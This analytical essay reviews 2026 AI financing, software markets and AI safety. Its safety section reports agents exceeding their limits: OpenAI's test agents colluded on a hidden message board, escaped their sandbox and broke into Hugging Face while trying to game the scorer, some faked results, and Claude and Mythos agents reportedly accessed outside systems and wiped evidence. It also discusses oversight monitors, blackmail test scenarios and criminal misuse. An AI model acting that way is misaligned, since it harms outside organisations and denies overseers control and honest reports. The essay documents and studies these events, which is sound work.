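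Benaich contrasts the hyperscalers, which can fund data centers from their own balance sheets, with Europe, which is slower to assemble public and private money. But in June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, in the third quarter. Beyond that point, a company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

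CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, depends more on future construction. It had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June and 4.2 gigawatts of contracted power on 11 August, so about a third of its contracted power was active. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, equipping the other 2.7 gigawatts would cost around $100 billion, although CoreWeave's landlords may pay for some of the buildings.

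To make such projects easier to finance, NVIDIA has formed a partnership with six financial institutions that aims to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The partnership is meant to help developers find and pay for sites, permits, power, cooling, networking and chips. Benaich's essay doesn't say how much the institutions have committed or who would bear the losses if a project failed.

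His name for NVIDIA, the "central bank for AI", partly fits because the company helps money flow to the rest of the industry. Unlike a central bank, though, NVIDIA can't create money in a crisis, and a collapse in AI spending would hurt its chip sales just when its customers most needed help.

### The worry about circular financing

Critics worry that some of the industry's revenue is its own money passed from one company to another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab spends it all on computing from a cloud company, which spends $7 billion of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker now reports $7 billion in sales and the cloud company $10 billion, although no customer outside these three companies has paid anything.

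Share prices can make this worse. When a lab's valuation rises, the companies that own part of it can report a paper gain as income, which may raise their share prices and make it easier for them to invest again. The process reverses if the valuation falls. The effect could reach well beyond the industry, since NVIDIA alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

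Defenders reply that suppliers often finance their customers. Car makers lend people money to buy cars, and the buyers end up with real cars, just as the lab in the example ends up with real computing capacity. If the lab uses that capacity to earn $15 billion from outside customers, the investment was a good one. If it earns only $3 billion, the lab, the cloud company and the chip maker all get into trouble at about the same time. Circular financing concentrates such a loss and can hide it for a while, but doesn't cause it.

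The important figure is therefore how much money comes from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic's run rate suggests it is a lot, because most of their revenue comes from people and businesses paying for subscriptions, coding tools and access to models. But some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money, so some of the revenue would disappear if funding collapsed.

Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, published in August, concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the frontier. Available financing doesn't mean the data centers will be profitable, because investors can fund one that never earns its money back.

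### Local opposition

Local opposition can also stop a data center that has funding. In Gallup's March poll, 71% opposed a local AI data center and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. With a typical sample of about 1,000 people, the margin of error would be around 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the poll measures opinions, including those of people who live nowhere near a proposed site, and respondents who oppose a data center may never go to a planning meeting.

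Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counts projects instead. It reported that opposition had blocked or delayed at least 45 in the second quarter, with nearly $68 billion in planned investment. That total doesn't measure lost investment, because it combines canceled projects with ones that may go ahead a few months later. The count also depends on judging whether opposition caused a delay, which can be hard when a project is also waiting for a grid connection.

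The 45 projects average about $1.5 billion each. At Epoch AI's price, that would buy only 40 megawatts of AI data center, which is small by current standards. The average may be this low because many developers announce the cost of the land and building but leave out the servers, the largest expense. If so, the $68 billion understates the investment at stake.

Measuring how much construction opponents are stopping would require a comparison with all the projects seeking approval in the same quarter. The $68 billion is more than a third of a quarter of the hyperscalers' $733 billion, but that isn't the share of construction being stopped, because developers would have spent the $68 billion over several years and many of them are not hyperscalers. Comparing the 45 projects with the 5,427 data centers that the United States already has, according to Quartz, doesn't help much either, because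 most of those are not new AI sites.

Voters have provided stronger evidence of opposition since Benaich published, rejecting AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November's elections, Constantin reports. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organized, so the result probably overstates opposition in towns generally. But it shows that the opposition in Gallup's poll can lead to binding decisions. A developer can often move to another county, but it then has to start again with permits and power, on top of the two years it takes to build.

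### Can the revenue repay the investment?

If the hyperscalers' $733 billion all went into AI equipment that lasts five years, they would need to earn back about $147 billion a year, before interest, electricity or staff costs. Some of the money goes into buildings that last much longer or serve other businesses, which lowers the figure, but next year's spending will add to it.

The data center owners receive only what the labs pay them for computing, so those payments, rather than the labs' $105 billion, should be compared with the $147 billion. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on computing at its third-quarter rate. Even if OpenAI paid twice as much, the two together would fall short of $147 billion, and some of their payments go to other suppliers. The rest has to come from other cloud customers and from the hyperscalers' own products, such as AI that helps them sell more advertising.

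Falling prices make repayment harder. If Epoch AI's trend continues, a chip bought today will compete in three years with chips that do about 3.3 times as much work per dollar. Its owner will have to charge less for it unless demand stays ahead of supply. Demand was still ahead in November, according to an overview of the chip market listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The strongest skeptical finding comes from AI100, a Stanford project in which experts assess the field every five years. In November 2026, its 12-person panel, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel wrote that investment in data centers and chips had surpassed earlier booms, but that AI's economic effect did not show up in national economic data or companies' returns. Stanford HAI had reached a slightly milder view in its AI Index, finding measurable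 productivity gains in narrow tasks but early and mixed evidence for whole economies.

This matters even for labs whose revenue is growing fast, because that revenue is an expense for their customers. A company may pay for coding agents for a year or two to avoid falling behind, but it will eventually want higher profits or lower costs. If it gets neither, it can cancel its subscription much faster than a hyperscaler can find another use for a data center.

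The panel's evidence probably lags behind the market, though. Most of the labs' revenue growth came in 2026, and companies often need time to reorganize their work before they benefit from a new technology. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. So far, the labs have shown that customers will pay for AI on a large scale, but not that those customers earn enough from it to keep paying for everything the hyperscalers are building.

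## Software companies: the share sell-off and the growth of AI-native firms

AI labs could get some of the money they need from what companies now spend on ordinary software. Fearing this, investors sold software shares in early February 2026, after Anthropic released legal, sales, marketing and data analysis plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The sell-off became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", from software as a service (SaaS), the industry's name for software rented by subscription.

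### How much software shares lost

Benaich writes that software stocks lost nearly $285 billion in two weeks, but he has the period and the companies wrong. Easton, Ren and Reinicke report in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* that the loss happened on a single day, Tuesday 3 February, and that it also included financial services companies and asset managers.

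The two-week loss was much larger. In that week alone, 164 stocks in the same three sectors lost $611 billion, even after a partial rebound on the Friday, according to Bloomberg (2026). *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* reports that the S&P 500's software and services index lost about $830 billion between 28 January and 4 February. A few days later, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, put the loss at about $1 trillion.

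Anthropic's plugins can't explain all of this. The $830 billion probably includes the $357 billion that Microsoft lost in one day in late January, when slower growth in its cloud business made investors nervous about its spending on AI. ServiceNow and SAP also fell after disappointing results. Software shares had been falling for months, and by 7 February the index had lost a quarter of its value since October, according to The Irish Times' *AI hype meets software reality in bloody week for stocks* (2026).

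The index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its late-January level. Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that it was up 5% for the year by 6 October, two days before Benaich published. By 27 November it had slipped to slightly down for the year, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (2026), though chip stocks had taken most of that month's losses.

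### Why agents could hurt a software company

Most business software is priced per user, or "seat". ABN AMRO's *Software stocks tumble as investors hit AI panic button* warns that if agents take over tasks, fewer employees use the software and the customer needs fewer licenses. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of 100 support workers, or $120,000 a year. If agents let 60 people handle the same number of calls, the bill drops to $72,000, even though the software still tracks every call.

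Customers might also stop renting software and build their own. Shipp, in *Software vs. Semiconductors*, describes the argument that there is little reason to pay for a program if developers can now write one in much less time. Even if few customers do this, a credible threat to leave is enough to get a discount at the next renewal. New competitors can also write software faster, which pushes prices down further.

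Share prices can fall a long way on such fears before revenue does, because they reflect expected profits over many years. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year from a company that pays out all its profits, and they expect those profits to grow by 6% a year indefinitely. By the standard formula, the company is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06), or 25, times next year's profit. If they lower their long-run growth forecast by just 1.4 percentage points, to 4.6%, the company is worth 18.5 times next year's profit. The shares lose 26%, which is about what the index lost by April. This also helps explain why the shares fell while analysts were raising their profit forecasts for 2026, as Bloomberg reported.

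There are good reasons to think established companies can keep their customers. The Irish Times lists security, data ownership and regulation as limits on how fast agents can replace existing software. A company that writes its own payroll program also has to protect it from hackers, update it when tax law changes and satisfy its auditors. Agents may even increase the use of some software. ABN AMRO points to databases, logging and security, because agents work much faster than people and create far more background activity.

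The optimists also expect a larger market. A vendor that charges $1,200 a year for an employee's software could charge far more for an agent that does much of that employee's job. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, calls the prediction that AI will end the subscription business "a false narrative". Benaich takes no firm side on software in general. He says investors have to decide whether agents will weaken a company's pricing power, expand its market or help a competitor replace it, well before the effect appears in revenue.

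### Results since February

Ten months of results are available, and they vary widely between companies. Most of the growth rates below come from IDC (2026), a market research firm, and are for the latest quarter as of August. The Salesforce figure is for the quarter that ended on 31 October, and Workday's is its forecast for subscription revenue over the full fiscal year.

| Company | Main business | Revenue growth |
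|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Tools for software teams | 28% |
| ServiceNow | Workflows for IT departments | 24% |
| BILL | Automated payments and invoices | 16% |
| Salesforce | Customer and sales records | 13% |
| Workday | Human resources and finance | 13% |
| Sprinklr | Customer service and marketing | 6.8% |
| LivePerson | Customer messaging | −12% |

Atlassian's growth is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that customers will build their own tools. Many of its users are programmers, who are better placed than anyone to do so. Its shares fell more than 16% in the worst week of February, but its revenue still grew by 28%.

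The fear about seats applies better to the customer service companies, since agents can already answer many customers' questions. But LivePerson was shrinking before 2026, so agents can explain at most part of its decline. Salesforce seems to expect more automation in customer service. It has bought one customer service start-up, Fin, for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy another, Cresta, for $2.7 billion, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

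Salesforce's own growth is weaker than it looks. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) notes that $470 million of its $11.6 billion in quarterly revenue came from Informatica, which it had acquired. Without Informatica, growth would have been about 8%. The chief executive, Marc Benioff, described customers' seats as "durable", but the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading because the forecast for the next quarter was lower than analysts had hoped.

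AI products are growing fast at these companies but are still too small to make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, reached $1.2 billion in annual recurring revenue by the middle of the year, according to Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play*. That is under 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this fiscal year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Workday Q3 2027* (2026) reports that Workday's AI products brought in nearly $150 million of new annual contract value in one quarter, more than triple the year before. But Workday expects its subscription revenue, almost $10 billion a year, to grow only 10% in the next quarter.

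The collapse that some investors feared in February has not happened so far. Analysts' forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in early October, Jose reports. Investors still doubt particular companies. In late November, shares in Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% for the year, and shares in Intuit, which makes tax software, were down 58%.

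Any damage from AI would take time to reach revenue, because a customer that signed a three-year contract in 2025 can't cut its seats until 2028. Benioff says Salesforce has been extending its contracts, which would delay any damage further. One strategist Jose quotes expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could make AI coding a bigger threat.

### Cybersecurity shares after Mythos

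Security companies went through the same cycle faster. On 27 March, news leaked that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5% that day, and Okta and Zscaler fell 6%, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026).

In April, Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to its Mythos Preview model because it had already found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Security shares fell again, with Zscaler down 8.6% on 9 April, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* notes that they fell even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's partners in the project.

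Investors then changed their minds, and both companies' shares rose more than 70% between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. A model that finds flaws quickly also helps attackers, so companies wanted more protection. In Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*, Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, says he spent eight years trying to interest other chief executives in security and credits Mythos with finally doing it.

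Benaich, whose firm also invests in security companies, calls the original fear "a silly take". He was right about demand, but the fear wasn't absurd, because a model that can find and fix flaws might replace some of security companies' products. Anthropic also helped the rebound by holding the model back and giving established security companies early access.

The share prices also rose before the money came in. The Jefferies analyst Joseph Gallo warned in June that the benefits of AI would take several years to arrive. By late November, CrowdStrike was up 72% for the year and Palo Alto 89%, down from triple-digit gains for both in early October.

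### How fast AI-native companies grow

Benaich uses preliminary second-quarter data from Standard Metrics to show that revenue is also growing quickly outside the frontier labs. The data compare AI-native companies, which built their products around AI, with AI-enabled ones, which added AI to existing software.

| Annualized revenue | AI-native, 75th percentile | AI-enabled, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
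| $1 million to $20 million | 256% | 90% |
| Above $20 million | 172% | 53% |

The 75th percentile is the growth rate that three quarters of the companies fall below, so about a quarter of the smaller AI-native companies grew by 256% or more in a year. A company with $2 million in revenue would reach about $7.1 million by growing 256%, and $3.8 million by growing 90%. In his chart, Benaich correctly describes this as growing "about three times as fast", but the first company ends the year with less than twice the revenue of the second.

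The typical AI company may grow much more slowly. In Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026), the median AI company with more than $20 million in revenue grew by 30%, against 27% for companies without AI. The gap was larger at the 90th percentile, where AI companies grew by 262% and the others by 211%. The report separates AI from non-AI companies, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Benaich's, but they are a good reason not to treat 172% as the normal growth rate of a larger AI company.

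The sample includes only venture-backed start-ups, and Standard Metrics' *Startup Benchmarking Report* for 2025 covers more than 10,000 of them. Venture investors choose companies they expect to grow fast, and they may have demanded even faster growth from AI companies because those were expensive to invest in.

The companies' ages are probably a bigger problem for the comparison. Many AI-native companies are only a few years old, and a three-year-old company can't have $20 million in revenue unless it has grown very fast. An older software company could have taken a decade to reach the same size. Some of the gap between 172% and 53% would therefore exist even if AI had no effect on growth.

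The size bands add to this because Standard Metrics sorts companies by their revenue at the end of the quarter, according to its *Q2 2025 startup benchmarking report* (2025). A company that grew from $300,000 to $1.1 million enters the lower band with growth of 267%, while one that shrank from $1.1 million to $900,000 drops out of it.

Failures can raise the figures in a similar way, an effect known as survivorship bias. Suppose the 20 slowest-growing of 100 companies close and stop reporting. The 75th percentile is then roughly the growth rate of the 20th fastest company instead of the 25th, so it rises even though no company has grown faster. If AI-native start-ups fail more often than older companies, this bias raises their figures more.

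High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* also found in 2025, using a separate sample, that AI-native companies grew faster in every revenue band. Among companies with revenue between $5 million and $20 million, AI-native ones grew by 90% and the others by 33%. High Alpha invests in software start-ups, and its comparison has the same problem with age. The gap in growth is probably real, but neither sample shows how much of it comes from AI, as Benaich concedes for the Standard Metrics data. A better test would compare companies of the same age and size before and after some of them adopted AI.

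### Agents outside programming

Benaich also cites OpenAI's research on Codex, its agent for programming and office work, to show that demand is spreading beyond software developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on business accounts between August 2025 and June 2026.

The full study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), used an automatic classifier to label each request as software development, other work or personal use. It then gave each user their most common label over 30 days. A "non-developer" is therefore someone who mostly uses it for things other than software development, whatever their job. A lawyer who uses Codex mainly to write scripts would count as a developer.

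These multiples are so large partly because few non-developers used Codex at first. It launched in April 2025 as a tool that people ran by typing commands, which was a poor fit for recruiters and salespeople. OpenAI later released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts, so some of the growth reflects easier access.

According to a later OpenAI report, *From assistance to execution* (2026), the number of weekly Codex users among business customers has risen since February by 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering. Engineering may still have added the most users if it started with many more. For example, a company that started with 1,000 engineers and 5 lawyers on Codex would now have 4,000 more engineers using it and 535 more lawyers.

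In June, only 17.3% of OpenAI's active business users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, and among personal accounts the share was below 1%. Codex produced 1.9% of the text that the average legal user at a business customer got from OpenAI's tools, and ChatGPT produced the rest. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that office workers made up about a fifth of Codex users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

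OpenAI's own staff are much further along. More than a quarter of what employees in business roles did with Codex was engineering or coding, which is relevant to the fear that customers will build their own software. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and plenty of expert colleagues, so other companies may not follow soon, but their use of Codex shows that people outside engineering will make their own tools when it is easy enough.

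Agents can also work through existing software instead of replacing it. On 2 December, Salesforce announced a plugin that lets salespeople update their records by talking to ChatGPT, and customers' existing permissions and workflows still apply. Salesforce keeps the data, but some employees may rarely open Salesforce itself, which could make it harder to justify a full-price seat for each of them.

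## Agents that attacked real systems, deliberate misuse and safety training

Companies that let agents work in their software rely on them to stay within their permissions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Benaich opens his safety section with this incident. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside reviewers have published accounts of it.

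### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through a specified security flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and should have had no contact with the internet or other agents.

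But the sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes there in May, and the notes grew into a message board. The server could also reach the internet, and the agents found ways to get online through it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some agents reaching the internet |
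| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume; agents set up a new board and reach the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
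| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and traces the intrusion to its own agents |

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its own agents' files.

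OpenAI let in three outside reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A few agents coordinated the others and assigned them tasks. Some agents ruined their chances at their own task to run an experiment for the group.

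### Why the agents did it

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved in the intended way. Either that estimate is too high, or OpenAI's models had already produced correct flags for dozens of tasks in some unintended way.

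Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected such a check, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to analyze 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

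Benaich draws the lesson that "a poorly specified objective can cause harm far beyond the original task", which is only partly right. The instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw, and the agents' written reasoning shows that many knew Hugging Face was out of bounds. But an agent with an impossible task had nothing to gain by stopping. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

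Earlier training had rewarded the opposite. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to get it, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The agents also influenced each other. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent that had supplied stolen credentials for the attack vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The reviewers found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

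### What should have stopped them

Containment was the more serious failure, because no developer can guarantee that every task it gives an agent is solvable. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they depended on a server that did, and that server had security flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI has monitors that check agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so detecting the same incident is a fairly easy test.

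Better monitoring also helps only if people act on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided not to stop the evaluation. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

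In OpenAI's tests, the instructions and harness from its commercial products made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. However, one hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found the credentials.

The new monitors examine actions as well as reasoning. Benaich reports that in OpenAI's sabotage tests, watching a model's actions caught far more hidden side tasks than reading its reasoning did. This monitoring depends on reliable records of those actions. Wijk and colleagues found results faked by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all in small and obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

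The reviewers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Their counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' motives. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

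Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its frontier training. One of the reviewers wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

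### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic has had similar problems on a smaller scale. In a September assessment, it describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, when Anthropic was gathering material for METR.

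Outside testers have seen such behavior too. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The institute also found that OpenAI's Sol had taken "unsanctioned" actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox software, the monitors found no model breaking out to reach something off limits. Models did exploit mistakes in how some sandboxes were set up, but Anthropic says this did not compromise any outside systems.

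The company has also built a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It could stop a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but it might not stop an agent from entering false information in a form on a public website, because that doesn't look like an escape.

### The defenders' problem

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruders had done. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The disclosure does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

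Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company.

A request to explain an attack command can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim, so to filter such requests correctly, the provider needs to know who is sending them. OpenAI's filters at first blocked even the METR and Redwood reviewers, who were investigating OpenAI's own incident on its premises. OpenAI then gave them access without the filters.

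The case for open models with strong cyber skills is that defenders can use them immediately, when a weekend intrusion leaves little time to apply for special access. Running the model in-house also avoids sending stolen passwords and customer data to another company. Filters on commercial models restrict defenders more than attackers, who can use an open model or, as in this case, don't depend on a commercial service at all.

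The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that runs its own model can close an abuser's account or tighten the filters, but once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see what they do with it. Many of them will be able to remove its safeguards. OpenAI expects that open models will soon match the skills of its attacking agents, and that criminals will adapt groups of such agents for deliberate attacks. Defenders would have the same models, but they also have to install every fix, which can take weeks even when a model finds the flaw in minutes.

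Benaich accepts that open models help both attackers and defenders, and wants the leading labs to make defensive tools reliably available to their customers. He forecasts that American labs will launch such products. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises choosing a model that can run in-house and testing it before an incident happens.

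That advice is sound, but it doesn't settle how capable an open model should be. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack logs, which takes much less skill than carrying out the attack. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, so the incident is weak evidence for releasing models with much stronger attack skills.

Smaller organizations may not be able to follow the advice. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. A small company would have to rent the hardware, and its data would then leave its premises. A commercial provider that has checked the company's identity in advance is probably a better solution.

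### Deliberate misuse

Much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from companies monitoring their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't show how common misuse is.

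One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

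Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases support this, but they don't show how much the attackers would have managed without AI. ShinyHunters, for instance, was already known for large thefts.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic attributes this partly to the safeguards on its stronger Mythos model. Mythos also had far fewer users who could misuse it.

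The weapons cases are new to Anthropic's reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists six, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and several other missile designs. It used several instances of Claude in place of a team of software engineers to write guidance and control code.

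The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code, since the rocket's engine, sensors or construction could also have been at fault. The planned range was a goal and doesn't show what the group could do. It is more worrying that the group got as far as a test while using a commercial service whose owner looks for this kind of misuse.

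If DeepLearning.AI's article is right about which models Hugging Face tried, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a company investigating a crime but let a weapons program get substantial help. Different filters may have been responsible. Still, the two cases show that making all filters stricter would not be enough, because filters can block legitimate users as well as miss misuse.

### Training on a constitution

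Developers can also try to change how a model behaves when no filter stops it. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude that sets out the values it wants the model to have and the reasons for them. Benaich highlights an experiment in which training on documents about the constitution, and on stories illustrating its values, reduced the rate of blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%.

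In the best-known scenario of this type, a model manages a company's email, which shows that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. The researchers run the scenario many times and count how often the model threatens to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown.

Anthropic also trained the model on similar dilemmas and rewarded it for behaving well. The model then did much better on the test, but no better on a separate set of automated audits that the training had not targeted. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown the same problem. After training on test-like situations, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

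This comparison makes the result with documents and stories more convincing. The stories showed AI systems behaving admirably, and neither they nor the documents looked much like the blackmail test, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of situation. Developers need models to do this because they can't foresee everything an agent will encounter.

Benaich suggests that explaining the reasons behind rules helps models apply them in new situations. That is plausible, but the drop from 65% to 19% doesn't prove it, because the training combined explanations with examples of good behavior. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers would have to compare training on documents that explain the rules with training on documents that only state them.

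A rate of 19% is still far too high for an agent with access to a company's email. The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the model, so the rate doesn't mean that Claude would blackmail one user in five. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a story as a test. Less blackmail doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. In later case studies of several companies' models, Anthropic looked at agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

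Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognized that what they were doing was wrong, but they continued because their tasks were impossible and other agents were doing the same. A blackmail scenario is probably an easier test, since it involves one model making one decision. To find out whether constitution training would still work in an incident like this one, researchers would need to give a group of agents impossible tasks, several days and a way to talk to each other, in a fully sealed sandbox.

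## The debate over slowing frontier development

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their research in 2026, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Most of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Both companies blame part of the summer's trouble on RL, because a model can earn a high score by cheating.

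### What the labs stopped

The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August statement from Anthropic, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. An "environment" is a training task and the software in which the model attempts it.

| When (2026) | What stopped | Condition for restarting |
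|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of RL on Mythos Preview | Return to an earlier version of the model and change the environments |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its RL environments for about a month | Every repaired environment passes a new review |
| Late July | OpenAI halts research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Each type of run meets new security rules |
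| Summer | OpenAI pauses RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| Summer | OpenAI puts its largest planned RL run on hold | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
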